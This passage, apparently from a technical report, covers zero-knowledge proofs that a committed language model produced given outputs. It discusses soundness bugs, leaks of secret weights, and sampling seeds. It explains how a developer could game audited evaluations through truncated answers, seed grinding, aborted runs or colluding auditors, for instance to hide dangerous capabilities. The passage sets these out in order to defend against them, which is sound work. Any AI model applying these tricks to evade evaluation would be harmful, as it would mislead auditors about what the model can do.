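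To prove a value, the prover repeatedly folds the list in half, replacing each neighbouring pair (a, b) with (1−r)a + rb. The entries of B, read row by row, are 2, 0, 1 and 3. Folding them with r = 3 gives −4 and 7, and folding these with r = 4 gives 40, which reduces to 6, the value of B̃(4, 3). The prover performs matching folds on the encoded list and commits to the results along the way. The verifier then checks 153 random positions to see that each folded list follows from the one before.

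The explanation above is slightly simplified. For security, the folding numbers must be fresh random challenges, so another sumcheck first moves the claim from (4, 3) to the point that the challenges define. At the end, Sable also merges the claims about all weights and intermediate values into a single evaluation proof. A developer who ran the model with different weights would fail that proof, because the openings wouldn't match C(W).

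### A whole transcript in one pass

South and colleagues proved a separate run of the model for each token. Sable proves a single run over the finished text. This gives the same guarantee because attention in these models is *causal*, meaning each position can only use information from itself and earlier positions.

In the first layer, the result at position 5 of a text depends only on tokens 1 to 5. Each later layer computes its result at position 5 using only the previous layer's results from positions 1 to 5. Tokens after the fifth therefore change nothing at position 5. When the model processes the complete text, its scores for possible next tokens at position 5 are the same as when the text was five tokens long.

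If the prompt has three tokens and the answer has four, the prover runs the model once over the first six tokens, leaving out the last because the model wrote nothing after it. Position 3 gives the scores for the first token of the answer, and positions 4, 5 and 6 give the scores for the other three. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prover uses lookups to show that no other token in the vocabulary scored higher. With random sampling, the proof must also cover how the seed selects each token.

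The prover supplies the answer as an input to this run, but it can't choose what that answer is. Each token must be the one the model produces from the prompt and any earlier tokens, so only one answer passes.

The equality is exact only for an integer model. In floating point, results depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers, and a single changed token can change everything after it.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished text. According to the paper, writing the step-by-step generation into a circuit would either make the circuit grow with the square of the text's length or require it to simulate computer memory, which takes a lot of computation.

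### Why the stopping rule matters

The checks so far establish that every token follows correctly from the ones before it, but not that the model had finished its answer. If a 500-token answer passes, its first 200 tokens also pass, so a developer could submit those as the complete answer.

Cutting the text earlier could change a score in either direction. A model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem and then replace it with a wrong one, so an earlier cut turns a failure into a success. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer could cut the answer just before the harmful instructions begin.

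Solberg therefore includes the stopping rule in the statement. Models end their answers with a special stop token. In a valid Sable proof, the answer either ends with a stop token or has reached a maximum length, and no earlier token is a stop token. The list of stop tokens and the maximum length are part of the public statement. An auditor has to fix both before the run, because a maximum of 200 tokens would make the truncated answer valid again.

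Other systems omit this rule. According to Solberg, a truncated answer passes as a complete one in FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic developed at about the same time. FlashProve checks one token per proof by default and offers a looser check for complete answers.

### How other systems differ

zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) already combined sumcheck for matrix products with a lookup argument for the other functions, and it had a special protocol for attention. The most important difference from Sable is the size of the field. zkLLM works modulo a prime of about 255 bits, which is far larger than any intermediate value in the model or any realistic number of lookups. Arithmetic with such large numbers is slow. Sable's 31-bit numbers each fit in one machine word, but Solberg has to prove that no calculation exceeds p. zkLLM also approximates functions such as softmax without specifying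 exactly which integer model a company should run.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The system merges the constraints for the non-linear steps into a smaller number and rearranges the circuit so that more of the work can run in parallel. Like zkLLM, it uses a large field. Gailly and colleagues, who developed DeepProve, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers a single token and say that zkLLM concentrates on components such as softmax. They aren't neutral, since most of them work at Lagrange Labs, a company with a competing product. If they are right, zkGPT could prove a multiple-choice answer but not an essay. DeepProve covers all generated tokens for GPT-2 and for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google.

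Other designs divide the proof into pieces. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so that the output of one layer must be the input of the next. Different machines can prove different layers at the same time. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, compared with 5,120 for the largest models in Sable's tests. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each type of operation its own proof method. Developers can combine these methods for different architectures.

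### Values that wrap around

Every equation in these proofs holds modulo p, but the model's definition uses ordinary whole numbers. A prover can exploit any case where an equation holds modulo p but is false in whole numbers.

The rounding check above has this weakness. Rounding 13/4 should give 3, but with p = 17 a prover could claim that it gives 8. The remainder is then 13 + 2 − 4 · 8 = −17, which is 0 modulo 17 and so within the allowed range. A second lookup prevents this by limiting the size of c so that 4c can't pass 17. Sable has such limits for every operation, and Solberg gives a table of bounds and a written proof that they suffice.

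These limits are easy to forget because honest provers never come near them. Sable sometimes has to multiply a value by a power of two instead of dividing it. During development, this step limited its output but not its input, and a random search found false values that passed. In normalisation, the product 130,050 · 2¹⁴ exceeds p by only 32,767, so without a limit the verifier would accept a wrong scale for a hidden state whose squares add up to 130,050. A forgery against one of the newer models in Solberg's tests exploits a comparison that is safe only if both sides are first divided by four. The forgery changes every token that a small test model generates, and a verifier that used the undivided comparison would accept it.

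All of these bounds assume that the weights lie between −127 and 127, which the proof doesn't check. Anyone can recompute C(W) from a public model's weights, but for a confidential model the developer computes it, and weights outside the range would invalidate the guarantee. A separate proof, needed once for each model, would check the range. Solberg estimates that it would take a small fraction of the work of one long proof but hasn't built it.

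The lookup tables and rounding constants need similar care, because a developer who supplies its own exponential table can change how the model behaves and still pass every lookup check. Solberg requires the verifier to get a hash of these constants from a public registry, not from the party that runs the model.

### Challenges that come too early

Sumcheck is sound only if the prover can't predict the challenges. In the 2 × 2 example, the prover who changed 12 to 13 needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. If the prover had known that the verifier would draw k = 4, it could have sent 1 + 8k + 11k². This polynomial has the required sum, and at k = 4 it gives 5, the same value the true matrices give, so the verifier would have accepted a false product.

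With the Fiat–Shamir transform, a programmer can cause this failure by accidentally leaving one message out of the hash, which lets the prover choose that message after seeing the challenge. Sable's prover therefore commits to all intermediate values and lookup counts before it derives Z, and it adds each sumcheck message to the hash before deriving the next challenge. The order has to be right for each of the about half a million challenges in a proof for 4,096 tokens.

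The transform also lets a dishonest prover make as many private attempts as its computing power allows, whereas a human verifier would become suspicious after the first failure. Solberg calculates that a prover who evaluates the hash Q times has at most about a Q · 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ chance of success. For 2⁸⁰ evaluations, that is about one in 11 million. Part of this margin exists because the protocol requires the prover to search through about a billion hashes before it learns which positions of the encoded lists the verifier will check.

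Solberg knows of no published result that covers one step of this calculation, which depends on how Sable combines lists of different lengths in one commitment. Solberg therefore builds the argument for that step from several related results. The estimated error at this step is far smaller than at the weakest step, so a modest mistake in the estimate wouldn't matter.

The attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov works even if the programmer makes no such mistake. Their rigged computation contains the hash function, so it can calculate the coming challenge and change its behavior accordingly. The attack targets a protocol called GKR, which Sable uses to add up its lookup fractions. This gives an auditor another reason to inspect the integer model.

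### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can also accept false proofs because its programmer forgot a check. Ordinary testing rarely reveals the missing check, since correct proofs still pass. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens consists of about 1.4 million messages, and the verifier has to check the length and format of each message as well as the mathematics.

Solberg tests the verifier with forgeries. The test suite damages each message of a valid proof in turn and confirms that the verifier rejects every damaged version. Other tests use the wrong weights, tokens that don't follow from the seed, or values that wrap around. When Solberg removed the limit on normalisation from both the prover and the verifier, the forged proof passed, which shows that this limit stops the forgery. These tests only cover attacks that someone has thought of, but the code is public, so outsiders can look for other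 attacks or write a second verifier and compare the two.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* presents a Lean formalisation of VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to proof systems that, like Sable, use hashes. Sable's security proofs have not been checked by machine, and Solberg lists this as future work.

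Solberg reports that, for FlashProve, Anthropic proved the protocol's soundness, completeness and zero knowledge in Lean but relied on testing for the C++ and CUDA programs that carry it out. The Lean proof covers only the protocol as specified, so it would still hold if the verifier's code left out a check. Some engineers now translate production code into Lean and prove properties of the translation, but they have mostly done this for small components such as field arithmetic and Merkle trees, and they must trust the translation tool.

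The kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. If the formal statement omits the stopping rule, Lean will certify a protocol that accepts truncated answers. A Lean proof rules out wrap-around errors only if the theorem connects the equations modulo p to the integer model, so a proof about sumcheck and commitments alone would not. Lean also doesn't verify the assumptions about the hash function, including the assumption behind Fiat–Shamir that its outputs are perfectly random.

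## Keeping the weights secret across many proofs

Soundness protects the verifier from a dishonest developer. The developer needs protection too, because it computes a proof's messages from its secret weights, and those messages can reveal the weights.

In the 2 × 2 example, the prover ended by stating that B̃(4, 3) = 6. If B is a secret weight matrix, this reveals that 6B₀₀ + 8B₀₁ + 9B₁₀ + 12B₁₁ = 6 modulo 17. One such equation leaves 4,913 possible matrices, but every new proof uses a new random point and so gives a new equation. Four proofs will usually be enough to solve for all four entries.

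### What zero knowledge requires

A proof system is zero-knowledge if there is a *simulator*, a program that takes only the public statement and produces proofs that nobody can tell apart from the developer's. The simulator doesn't have the weights, so its proofs can't contain any information about them, and neither can the developer's proofs, since they look the same.

The simulator can make convincing proofs without the weights because it chooses the verifier's challenges in advance. It could presumably do the same for false statements, but this doesn't contradict soundness, since no real prover can choose the challenges. In the sumcheck example, a prover who knew that k would be 4 could get a false matrix product accepted.

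With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenges come from a hash function, so the simulator must also control what the hash function returns. This is possible only in a thought experiment, because the real function is fixed and public. Song describes such a simulator for FlashProve-Next. The simulator draws all the challenges first, then picks random messages that satisfy every equation the verifier will check. It builds Merkle trees with matching values in the places the verifier opens and random data everywhere else. Finally, it sets the hash outputs to the challenges it drew.

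### Masks and hiding commitments

A simulator can only imitate the real messages if they look random. The prover makes them look random by adding random numbers, called *masks*.

In the sumcheck example, the prover sent g(k) = 7 + 15k + 11k², which depends on the weights. To hide it, the prover first commits to a random quadratic, say R(k) = 1 + 4k + 6k², and states that R(0) + R(1) = 12. The verifier replies with a random nonzero multiplier, say 2. They then run sumcheck on g + 2R = 9 + 6k + 6k². Its values at 0 and 1 should add up to 6 + 2 · 12 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17, and they do, since 9 + 21 = 30.

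Every quadratic with this sum was equally likely, so the message reveals nothing about g beyond the sum, which the verifier already knew. The prover can't pick R to cover up a false claim because it commits to R before it learns the multiplier.

The commitment to the weights also needs masks. Suppose a list contains only two weights, 3 and 5. A Reed–Solomon code encodes them as the values of the polynomial 3 + 5X at four points, for instance 1, 4, 13 and 16. Modulo 17, these values are 8, 6, 0 and 15. Anyone who sees the first value learns that the weights add up to 8, and any two values are enough to work out both weights.

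If the prover adds a random term, the polynomial becomes 3 + 5X + rX². The first opened value is then 8 + r, which could be anything. The second is 6 + 16r, and the two add up to 14 modulo 17 whatever r is, so opening both still reveals something about the weights. Each random number hides one opened value, so a commitment with a million random numbers can hide a million.

The prover must also add a random number, called a *salt*, to each piece of data before hashing it into the Merkle tree. Without the salt, anyone who guessed the data could check the guess by hashing it. Wang's NanoZK instead hides the values between layers by committing to them with a point on an elliptic curve, computed from the values and a random number. For any possible values, some random number gives the same point, so even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the real ones. To claim different values, a prover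 would have to find the matching random number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Each mask is safe for only one proof. If a prover uses the same mask R twice, anyone can combine the two proofs so that R cancels out. Song therefore tells provers to erase masks after use and never to restore them from a saved copy of the machine's memory.

A verifier wouldn't notice this kind of mistake, because a proof with reused masks still passes every check. The developer therefore has to get the prover's code right to keep its own weights secret. FlashProve's machine-checked proofs don't cover its prover program, and according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match.

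### How 19,000 proofs reveal a model

Sable has none of these masks, and Solberg calculates how quickly its commitment would expose secret weights.

Take a list of 2²³ weights, or about 8.4 million. The encoding turns it into 2²⁴ symbols, which the Merkle tree stores in groups of four, making 2²² groups. Each proof opens 153 of these groups at random. After T proofs, the chance that a particular group is still unopened is

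(1 − 2⁻²²)^(153T) ≈ e^(−153T/2²²).

Any half of the symbols is enough to recover the whole list, just as any two of the four values were enough in the small example. An attacker who collects proofs therefore succeeds when the unopened share falls to one half:

e^(−153T/2²²) = 1/2, so T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000.

The same proofs also open every other list of weights, so the attacker can then recover the entire model with ordinary linear algebra.

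With one proof per item, a suite of 1,000 items takes 1,000 proofs, and 19 suites would reveal the model. If the rules require 20 answers to each question, one suite would reveal it. Sable can put several texts of equal length into a single proof. With four items per proof, a suite would take 250 proofs, and the developer could run about 76 suites before revealing the model.

Stopping well short of 19,000 proofs may not be safe. After 1,000 proofs, an attacker has about 7 per cent of the equations needed to solve for the weights directly. However, each weight has only about 8 bits, while an encoded symbol has 31, so about a quarter of those equations could in principle be enough to determine the weights. Finding the solution might still be too hard in practice. The proofs also reveal some of the model's intermediate values, which give an attacker further clues.

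A developer could show the proofs to only one auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but the auditor would gradually acquire a copy of the model from them. Solberg names the missing protections: random symbols in every list, salted leaves, and masks for the sumcheck and lookup messages. All are standard techniques, but nobody has analysed how they would work together in Sable's prover, which handles the model one piece at a time.

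### Commitments with and without a limit

FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can cover only a limited number of requests. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches. Help Net Security gives it as roughly 16 million requests, which is consistent, since 688,127 batches of 24 contain 16.5 million. Like the small example, FlashProve uses Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees, so we would expect a limit, because the commitment has a fixed supply of random numbers and each batch uses up some of them.

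With full batches and one proof per item, 16.5 million requests would cover about 16,500 suites of 1,000 items. But FlashProve's default is one token per proof, so a suite of 1,000 answers with 500 tokens each would need 500,000 proofs, and the commitment would last for about 33 suites. Proofs for customers' requests would count toward the same limit.

After that, the developer has to commit to the weights again (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). This takes only about 39 minutes. The bigger problem is that the new commitment uses new random numbers, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it contains the same weights as the old one. To keep an old score, the developer would need to prove that both commitments contain the same weights or repeat the evaluation.

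Song argues that every hash-based commitment of this type stops hiding the weights after enough proofs if the verifier reads the encoded weights in public. Fresh masks in each proof don't help, because the encoded weights were fixed when the developer published the commitment.

FlashProve-Next avoids the problem by never showing the encoded weights to the verifier. A random challenge selects 123 positions, as in an ordinary proof. The prover then puts the values at those positions and their Merkle tree paths into the secret witness of the zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the values belong to the published commitment and agree with the weights used in the computation. New masks hide the witness each time, so an attacker can't collect values across proofs. Song's security theorem allows for 2⁴⁸ proofs, or about 280 trillion.

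This design needs about 64 bytes of storage per weight, and its soundness relies on an extra assumption about the hash function that runs inside the proof. The evidence for secrecy is also less complete than one would expect from the theorem. Masking within a single proof has been machine-checked, but the argument for many proofs is a conventional written one. Song lists the simulator for the faster version of the prover as an open problem, and a test on a 30-billion-weight model used public weights.

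### Leaks outside the proof

A perfect simulator's guarantee doesn't cover information that the developer releases in other ways. FlashProve, for example, hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae. Song tries to hide the number and width of the layers by padding every proof to a public maximum size, but the current version still makes the rough dimensions of ordinary models public.

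A proof's size and the time needed to produce it can also depend on the secret computation. Anthropic warns that an attacker might learn something about the weights by timing FlashProve's prover, and Infobae reports that the current version doesn't address this risk. FlashProve-Next's security requirements include fixed-size proofs and release times that don't depend on anything secret. Such release times are easier to arrange in an evaluation than in a live chat, because the developer can finish all the proofs first and publish them together on an agreed date.

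Failure to produce a proof can also leak information. If the proof covers an integer copy of the model, that copy and the floating-point original on the server will give different outputs for some requests, and an honest provider can't produce a proof for those requests. Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model, so a simulator without the weights can't determine which requests should fail.

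Song argues that strict zero knowledge therefore allows no such failures. If one response in 2²⁰ (about a million) fails for this reason, an attacker who sends 2²⁰ requests has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Announcing an outage whenever a proof fails would reveal the same information. The practical harm is probably small, since each failure shows only that something unusual happened on one input, but the leak still breaks the formal guarantee.

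FlashProve-Next avoids such failures by checking the server's own arithmetic, but this works only if the chips and software stay within their stated error limits. Song's measurements supported that assumption in one configuration and contradicted it in another.

In a committed evaluation, the developer can avoid the mismatch by running the integer model itself. Even then, Sable's prover has to stop if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences chosen to cause problems. If the weights are public, anyone can rerun the input to confirm that the prover had to stop, but an auditor can't do this when the weights are secret, so a developer could falsely claim that it stopped to avoid revealing a bad answer. The rule that a missing proof counts as a failure should therefore apply to single items as well.

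### When the answers must stay secret

In both Sable and FlashProve, the prompt and the answer are part of the public statement, which zero knowledge doesn't hide. Anyone who can check a proof can also read them, and a competitor could use them to train an imitation of the model. If the model is already on sale, 1,000 published answers add little to what the competitor could buy, but they matter more if the developer hasn't released the model.

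A public seed reveals more about the model's probabilities than the text alone does. In the tin example, anyone who knows that u₃ was 0.71 and that the model answered "Ti" can work out that "Sn" had a probability of at most 0.71, and that "Sn" and "Ti" together had more than 0.71. Further runs with other seeds would narrow down both numbers. Song similarly warns that if the secret key behind FlashProve-Next's random choices leaks, every known response limits what the model's probabilities could have been.

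Publishing a model's answers to tests of dangerous capabilities could do direct harm, because a correct answer might explain how to make a biological weapon. The questions may be sensitive too, because they can reveal which steps the testers consider difficult. Giving the transcripts only to an auditor limits the danger but creates another copy that someone could steal. To avoid this, the developer would have to move the answers, and possibly the questions, into the secret witness and publish only the score. The proof would then have to cover the grading too, because nobody outside the company could read the answers and check the grades.

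## Proving sampled outputs and preventing seed grinding

Before a proof can cover grading, it must show that the answers came from a fair random draw. In the three-question suite, changing only the seed raised the score from 2/3 to 3/3.

Several proof systems leave this problem open. Wang's NanoZK doesn't cover random sampling, but Wang says it could be added by committing to the random numbers or revealing them. Gong and colleagues assume that the provider uses a public, committed seed. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling. A committed seed prevents the developer from changing the random numbers later, but the developer could have tried thousands of seeds before committing to one.

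### From scores to a token

A language model's last step gives every candidate token j a raw score zⱼ. *Temperature sampling* turns these scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T).

T is the temperature, and a lower T favours the highest-scoring tokens. On the tin question, "Sn", "Ti" and "Tn" had probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 at T = 1. These become 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05 at T = 0.5, and 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23 at T = 2.

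The three-question suite used the *inverse-CDF* rule, which picks the token whose segment of the line from 0 to 1 contains a random number u. With u = 0.71, the model answers "Ti" at temperature T = 1 but "Sn" at T = 0.5. The evaluation rules must therefore fix the temperature before the run, or the developer could change the temperature to correct a wrong answer.

Once the seed determines u, choosing the token is a deterministic calculation that a developer can prove. Solberg's system Sable does it in whole numbers. It gives the top token a weight of 4,096 and every other token a weight in proportion to its probability, rounded to the nearest whole number. At T = 1, "Sn" gets 4,096, "Ti" 2,234 and "Tn" 1,117, for a total of Z = 7,447. The seed supplies a whole number u below 2³⁰, and the prover computes w = uZ/2³⁰, rounded down. If u is 0.71 of its maximum, w is 5,287. "Sn" covers 0 to 4,095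 and "Ti" covers 4,096 to 6,329, so the model must output "Ti".

To prove this, the prover looks up the weight of every token in the vocabulary, about 152,000 for one of the tested models. A sumcheck then proves the total of all the weights, the sum of those before the chosen token, and the chosen token's own weight. The verifier computes u itself, and lookups show that w is in the right range. The product uZ can approach 2⁶⁰, far above Sable's prime of about 2³¹, so the prover splits the numbers into 10-bit pieces and multiplies them with carries, as in long multiplication. Apart from the work on the vocabulary, the proof requires 21 committed numbers and 18 lookups per generated token.

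Rounding gives a weight of 0 to any token with less than about 1/8,192 of the top token's probability, so the model can never output it. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with such a token once in 10,000 requests. A server that samples without a cutoff would produce about 100 of these answers in a million requests, but Sable's version would produce none, whatever the seed. An auditor looking for rare behaviour therefore needs a finer table of weights.

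### The Gumbel-max alternative

*Gumbel-max* sampling draws a separate random number vⱼ between 0 and 1 for each token. It then picks the token with the highest value of

ln pⱼ + Gⱼ, where Gⱼ = −ln(−ln vⱼ).

Suppose the seed gives 0.30 for "Sn", 0.80 for "Ti" and 0.50 for "Tn". The three values are then −0.78, 0.30 and −1.53, so the model outputs "Ti".

This rule selects each token with its correct probability. The winner is also the token with the smallest −ln(vⱼ)/pⱼ, which behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at an average rate of pⱼ. The chance that a particular alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the total rate. Since the probabilities add up to 1, that chance is pⱼ.

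Gumbel-max is less sensitive than inverse-CDF to small numerical differences. A small change in one token's probability moves the boundaries of all the tokens after it under inverse-CDF, whereas under Gumbel-max it can change the chosen token only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. Song compared the rules on artificial scores for 4,096 tokens. When two sets of scores differed by a little noise, Gumbel-max chose the same token for both 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for inverse-CDF.

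The disadvantage is that the proof must cover a random number for every token in the vocabulary. Song's FlashProve-Next therefore combines the rules. It divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens, picks a group by Gumbel-max, and picks a token within the group by inverse-CDF. This cuts the hashing needed for the random numbers more than 50-fold, and the two sets of scores still agree 87 per cent of the time.

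FlashProve-Next checks floating-point arithmetic, so it has to accept any token that an honest server could have picked within the permitted rounding errors. A provider that knows the random numbers can therefore choose between tokens that are nearly tied. Song estimates the width of this band of near-ties at about 0.25 per cent for 32-bit scores at T = 1, rising to about 1 per cent at T = 0.2. With 16-bit scores it would be 8 to 24 per cent, so Song requires 32-bit scores. Song accepts the remaining freedom because it saves a provider no computation, but in an evaluation, one changed word early in an answer can change the grade. An exact integer model does not let the provider choose between nearly tied tokens.

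An auditor with access to the weights wouldn't need these measures. Song describes *DiFR* (2025) as a method in which the provider and the verifier use synchronised seeds, so the verifier can rerun the model and compare the results. Rerunning the model requires the weights, so this method can't be used when the model is confidential.

### What goes into the seed

Sable computes the seed r with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

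r = SHA-256("seed", nonce, C(W), SHA-256(prompt), policy).

The nonce is a 256-bit random number from the client, which in an evaluation would be the auditor. The policy sets the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. For the token at position t, Sable hashes r and t together and takes the last 30 bits as u. Anyone with the public statement can repeat this calculation, so only one sequence of random numbers will pass. A judge model that samples its grades could get its seeds from the same nonce.

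The nonce is the only input that the developer can't know or influence. The other inputs tie the draw to one model, one prompt and one policy, so different prompts get unrelated random numbers even if the auditor reuses a nonce.

The developer can exploit those other ingredients if it can still change them after seeing the nonce. An extra space at the end of the system prompt hardly affects the question, but it gives a completely different seed. Sable can also prove several texts of equal length in one batch, with a single seed derived from all their prompts in order, so a batch of four prompts can be reordered to give 24 different seeds. The auditor therefore has to fix the exact text of the prompts, their order and their division into batches before releasing the nonce.

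### How much a developer can gain

Suppose first that the developer can retry each question separately. If the model answers correctly with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.2 and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A model whose true score on a suite of such questions is 20 per cent would therefore score about 89 per cent.

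On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer wants the model to fail. A question then counts as correct only if the model gets it right in all k tries, which happens with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.5 and ten tries, this is about 0.1 per cent, so a model that knows half of the dangerous material would appear to know almost none of it.

A developer who can only retry the whole suite gains much less, because lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. If the model answers each of n questions correctly with the same independent probability p, the score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions and p = 0.5, this is 5 percentage points.

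The best of 1,000 runs scores below a given value only if every run does. The chance of this is one half when each run has a probability of 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.9993, of scoring below that value. On a normal curve, that value is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is 16 points here. The best run will therefore typically score about 66 per cent instead of 50, and the worst about 34.

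Further retries add little, since even a million runs shift the score by only about 24 points. A longer suite also limits the gain, to about 5 points for the best of 1,000 runs on 1,000 questions. Retrying individual questions raises the score far more than rerunning the whole suite, even with the same total number of answers. If a model has a 50 per cent chance on each of 100 questions, a developer who generates 1,000 answers can score 99.9 per cent by trying each question ten times and keeping the best answer, but only about 57 per cent by running the whole suite ten times and reporting the best run.

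Grinding also takes little time compared with proving, because the developer needs a proof only for the run it reports. In Solberg's measurements, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so a developer could try 40 seeds in private in less time than it takes to produce the one proof.

Seed grinding is worst when every question has its own nonce and the auditor replaces any nonce on request, because the developer can then retry questions one at a time. The auditor can prevent this by issuing one nonce for the whole suite and deriving each question's seed from it.

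### Where the randomness can come from

The simplest defence is for the auditor to send a random nonce after the developer has committed to the weights and both sides have fixed the rules. In the procedure described earlier, the auditor can send the nonce with the tests. This convinces the auditor, who knows that the nonce was fresh. An outsider who reads the proof later has to trust the auditor, because the developer could have found a favourable nonce and asked a colluding auditor to send it. Publishing the nonce with a date doesn't help if the two are colluding.

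Both sides can instead contribute to the seed by *commit-and-reveal*. Each side picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are published, they reveal the numbers and add them to get the seed. If they add modulo 17, for example, an auditor's 14 and a developer's 5 give a seed of 2. The seed is random as long as at least one side picks its number randomly. Without the commitments, a developer who saw the auditor's 14 first could choose a number that produces any seed it wanted.

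The party that reveals last can calculate the seed before deciding whether to reveal. If that is the developer, it can run the suite in private and claim a technical problem if the score is bad. It is safer for the developer to reveal first, because the auditor can still back out but gains nothing by it without knowing the weights.

*VeriLLM* (2025) uses a related method to decide which parts of a computation to audit. Every participating computer commits to its intermediate values, and a hash of all the commitments becomes the public seed. The paper argues that nobody can predict the seed when committing. This holds only if the commitments appear simultaneously. If they appear one by one, the last participant can calculate the seed for several versions of its own commitment and post the version that gives the seed it prefers.

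A *public randomness beacon* removes the need to trust the auditor. This service publishes a new random number at fixed times, such as once a minute, and keeps the old ones available. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one. The rules might require the seed to come from the number published at noon on 3 March, and anyone can check this afterwards.

A beacon doesn't prevent seed grinding if the rules don't name the exact time of the number to use. A developer who can use any number from the same day has 1,440 seeds to choose from, which is enough for the 16-point gain calculated above. A beacon also fails if its operator shares numbers in advance, although combining several beacons makes this harder. Song mentions a proof system called SLP that needs an outside beacon to choose which parts of a computation it proves. Without one, a dishonest provider could test a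 new selection every 12.5 milliseconds, or almost 7 million a day.

Public seeds also leak information about a confidential model's probabilities. A *verifiable random function* can keep the seeds secret. The developer needs a secret key to compute the function's output, but anyone can check the output with the public key. Each input has exactly one valid output. The developer publishes the public key first, and the auditor then supplies a nonce as the input. If the zero-knowledge proof includes the output check, only the developer learns the seed.

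This only works if the developer chooses the key before it knows the inputs. On a public benchmark with no nonce, a developer could generate thousands of keys, run the suite with each and publish the best result. FlashProve-Next uses a similar secret sampling key. The provider commits to one key per model identifier and can't change it between requests, but it chooses the key itself.

### Changing the salt

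Deriving the seed from C(W) and the tests alone, with no outside randomness, would let the developer produce a proof without contacting anyone.

Deriving the seed from C(W) is unsafe if the commitment hides the weights, because such a commitment includes a random number, or salt. The developer can change the salt, keep the same weights, and get a new C(W) and a new seed. In FlashProve-Next, the public model identifier is a hash of several commitments and an outer salt, so computing a new identifier takes a single hash. The setup proof for an identifier took about an hour for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but a developer who used these identifiers as seeds could try thousands in private and make the proof only for the one it published.

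Removing the salt wouldn't prevent seed grinding, because the developer could still change one unimportant weight by 1, which would change C(W) and almost nothing else. The solution is again a nonce issued after C(W) is on the public record. Sable's proofs also have a field for a salt that the prover chooses, but Solberg excludes it from the sampling seed. A new salt would therefore change the proof's challenges but not the model's answer.

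### Aborting until a good nonce comes

A late nonce doesn't prevent seed grinding if the developer can ask for another one. Solberg points out that a server could keep refusing a request until the client's nonce gives a favourable seed. Solberg suggests that clients either count refusals for each prompt or send nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer.

Even one restart can raise a score. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If the developer can restart the whole suite once, and does so whenever the score is below 50, the average score rises by about 2 points. If the developer can instead restart each wrongly answered question once, the average rises to 75 per cent. Withholding a whole evaluation is a cruder form of the same manipulation, and the public register addresses it.

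An honest developer can also lose a run to a power cut or a broken chip, so banning all restarts would be harsh. An integer model gives the same answer every time it runs with the same seed, so the developer can restart as often as necessary with the original nonce, and the auditor never needs to issue a new one. If the developer still can't produce a proof, the rule for missing proofs applies to that question.

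In one of its modes, FlashProve-Next similarly protects the random numbers that decide which parts of a response the verifier checks. The provider first sends a hash that fixes the response and the record of its computation. The client stores this hash and only then releases an unpredictable seed. The final proof must match both the stored hash and the seed, so the provider can't replace the record after learning which parts will be checked. An auditor could store the developer's commitments in the same way before releasing a sampling nonce.

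### Nonces chosen by the server

In FlashProve-Next, the client and the server each supply a nonce for sampling. The server's nonce protects the weights because a fresh one changes the random numbers for every request. Otherwise, a client could repeat a request with the same random numbers and small changes to the prompt, and the answers would gradually reveal the model's probabilities.

The server picks its nonce after it has received the client's, so it can try many and use the one that gives the best answer. Song explicitly excludes this from the system's guarantees. The exclusion is reasonable for a system aimed at providers who cut costs, because generating every answer ten times would cost them more. But a company that wants a better evaluation score may readily accept ten times the computing cost.

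An evaluation can keep the server nonces secret without letting the developer choose them after seeing the auditor's nonce. The developer commits to a secret key before the auditor releases its nonce. Each server nonce is then a fixed function of that key and the question's number, and the proof confirms the calculation.

### What greedy decoding measures

The rules can remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which leaves no seed to grind. The model then always picks its highest-scoring token, a method called *greedy decoding*. In Sable, ties go to the token with the lower number, and the nonce has no effect on the answer. A server can reuse an old proof for a repeated prompt because the answer would be the same.

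However, greedy decoding shows only one of the answers a model might give. On the tin question, it picks "Sn" and gets full marks, although a customer using the model at T = 1 would see a wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. If "Sn" had a probability of 0.40 and "Ti" 0.45, the greedy score would be zero, even though the customer would still get the right answer 40 per cent of the time.

This matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98 per cent of the time and complies 2 per cent of the time, depending on the first token. The greedy answer is always a refusal, but someone who asks 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A product that samples its answers therefore needs a sampled evaluation, though a proved greedy score is suitable as a repeatable check that two tests used the same model.

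### Several samples per question

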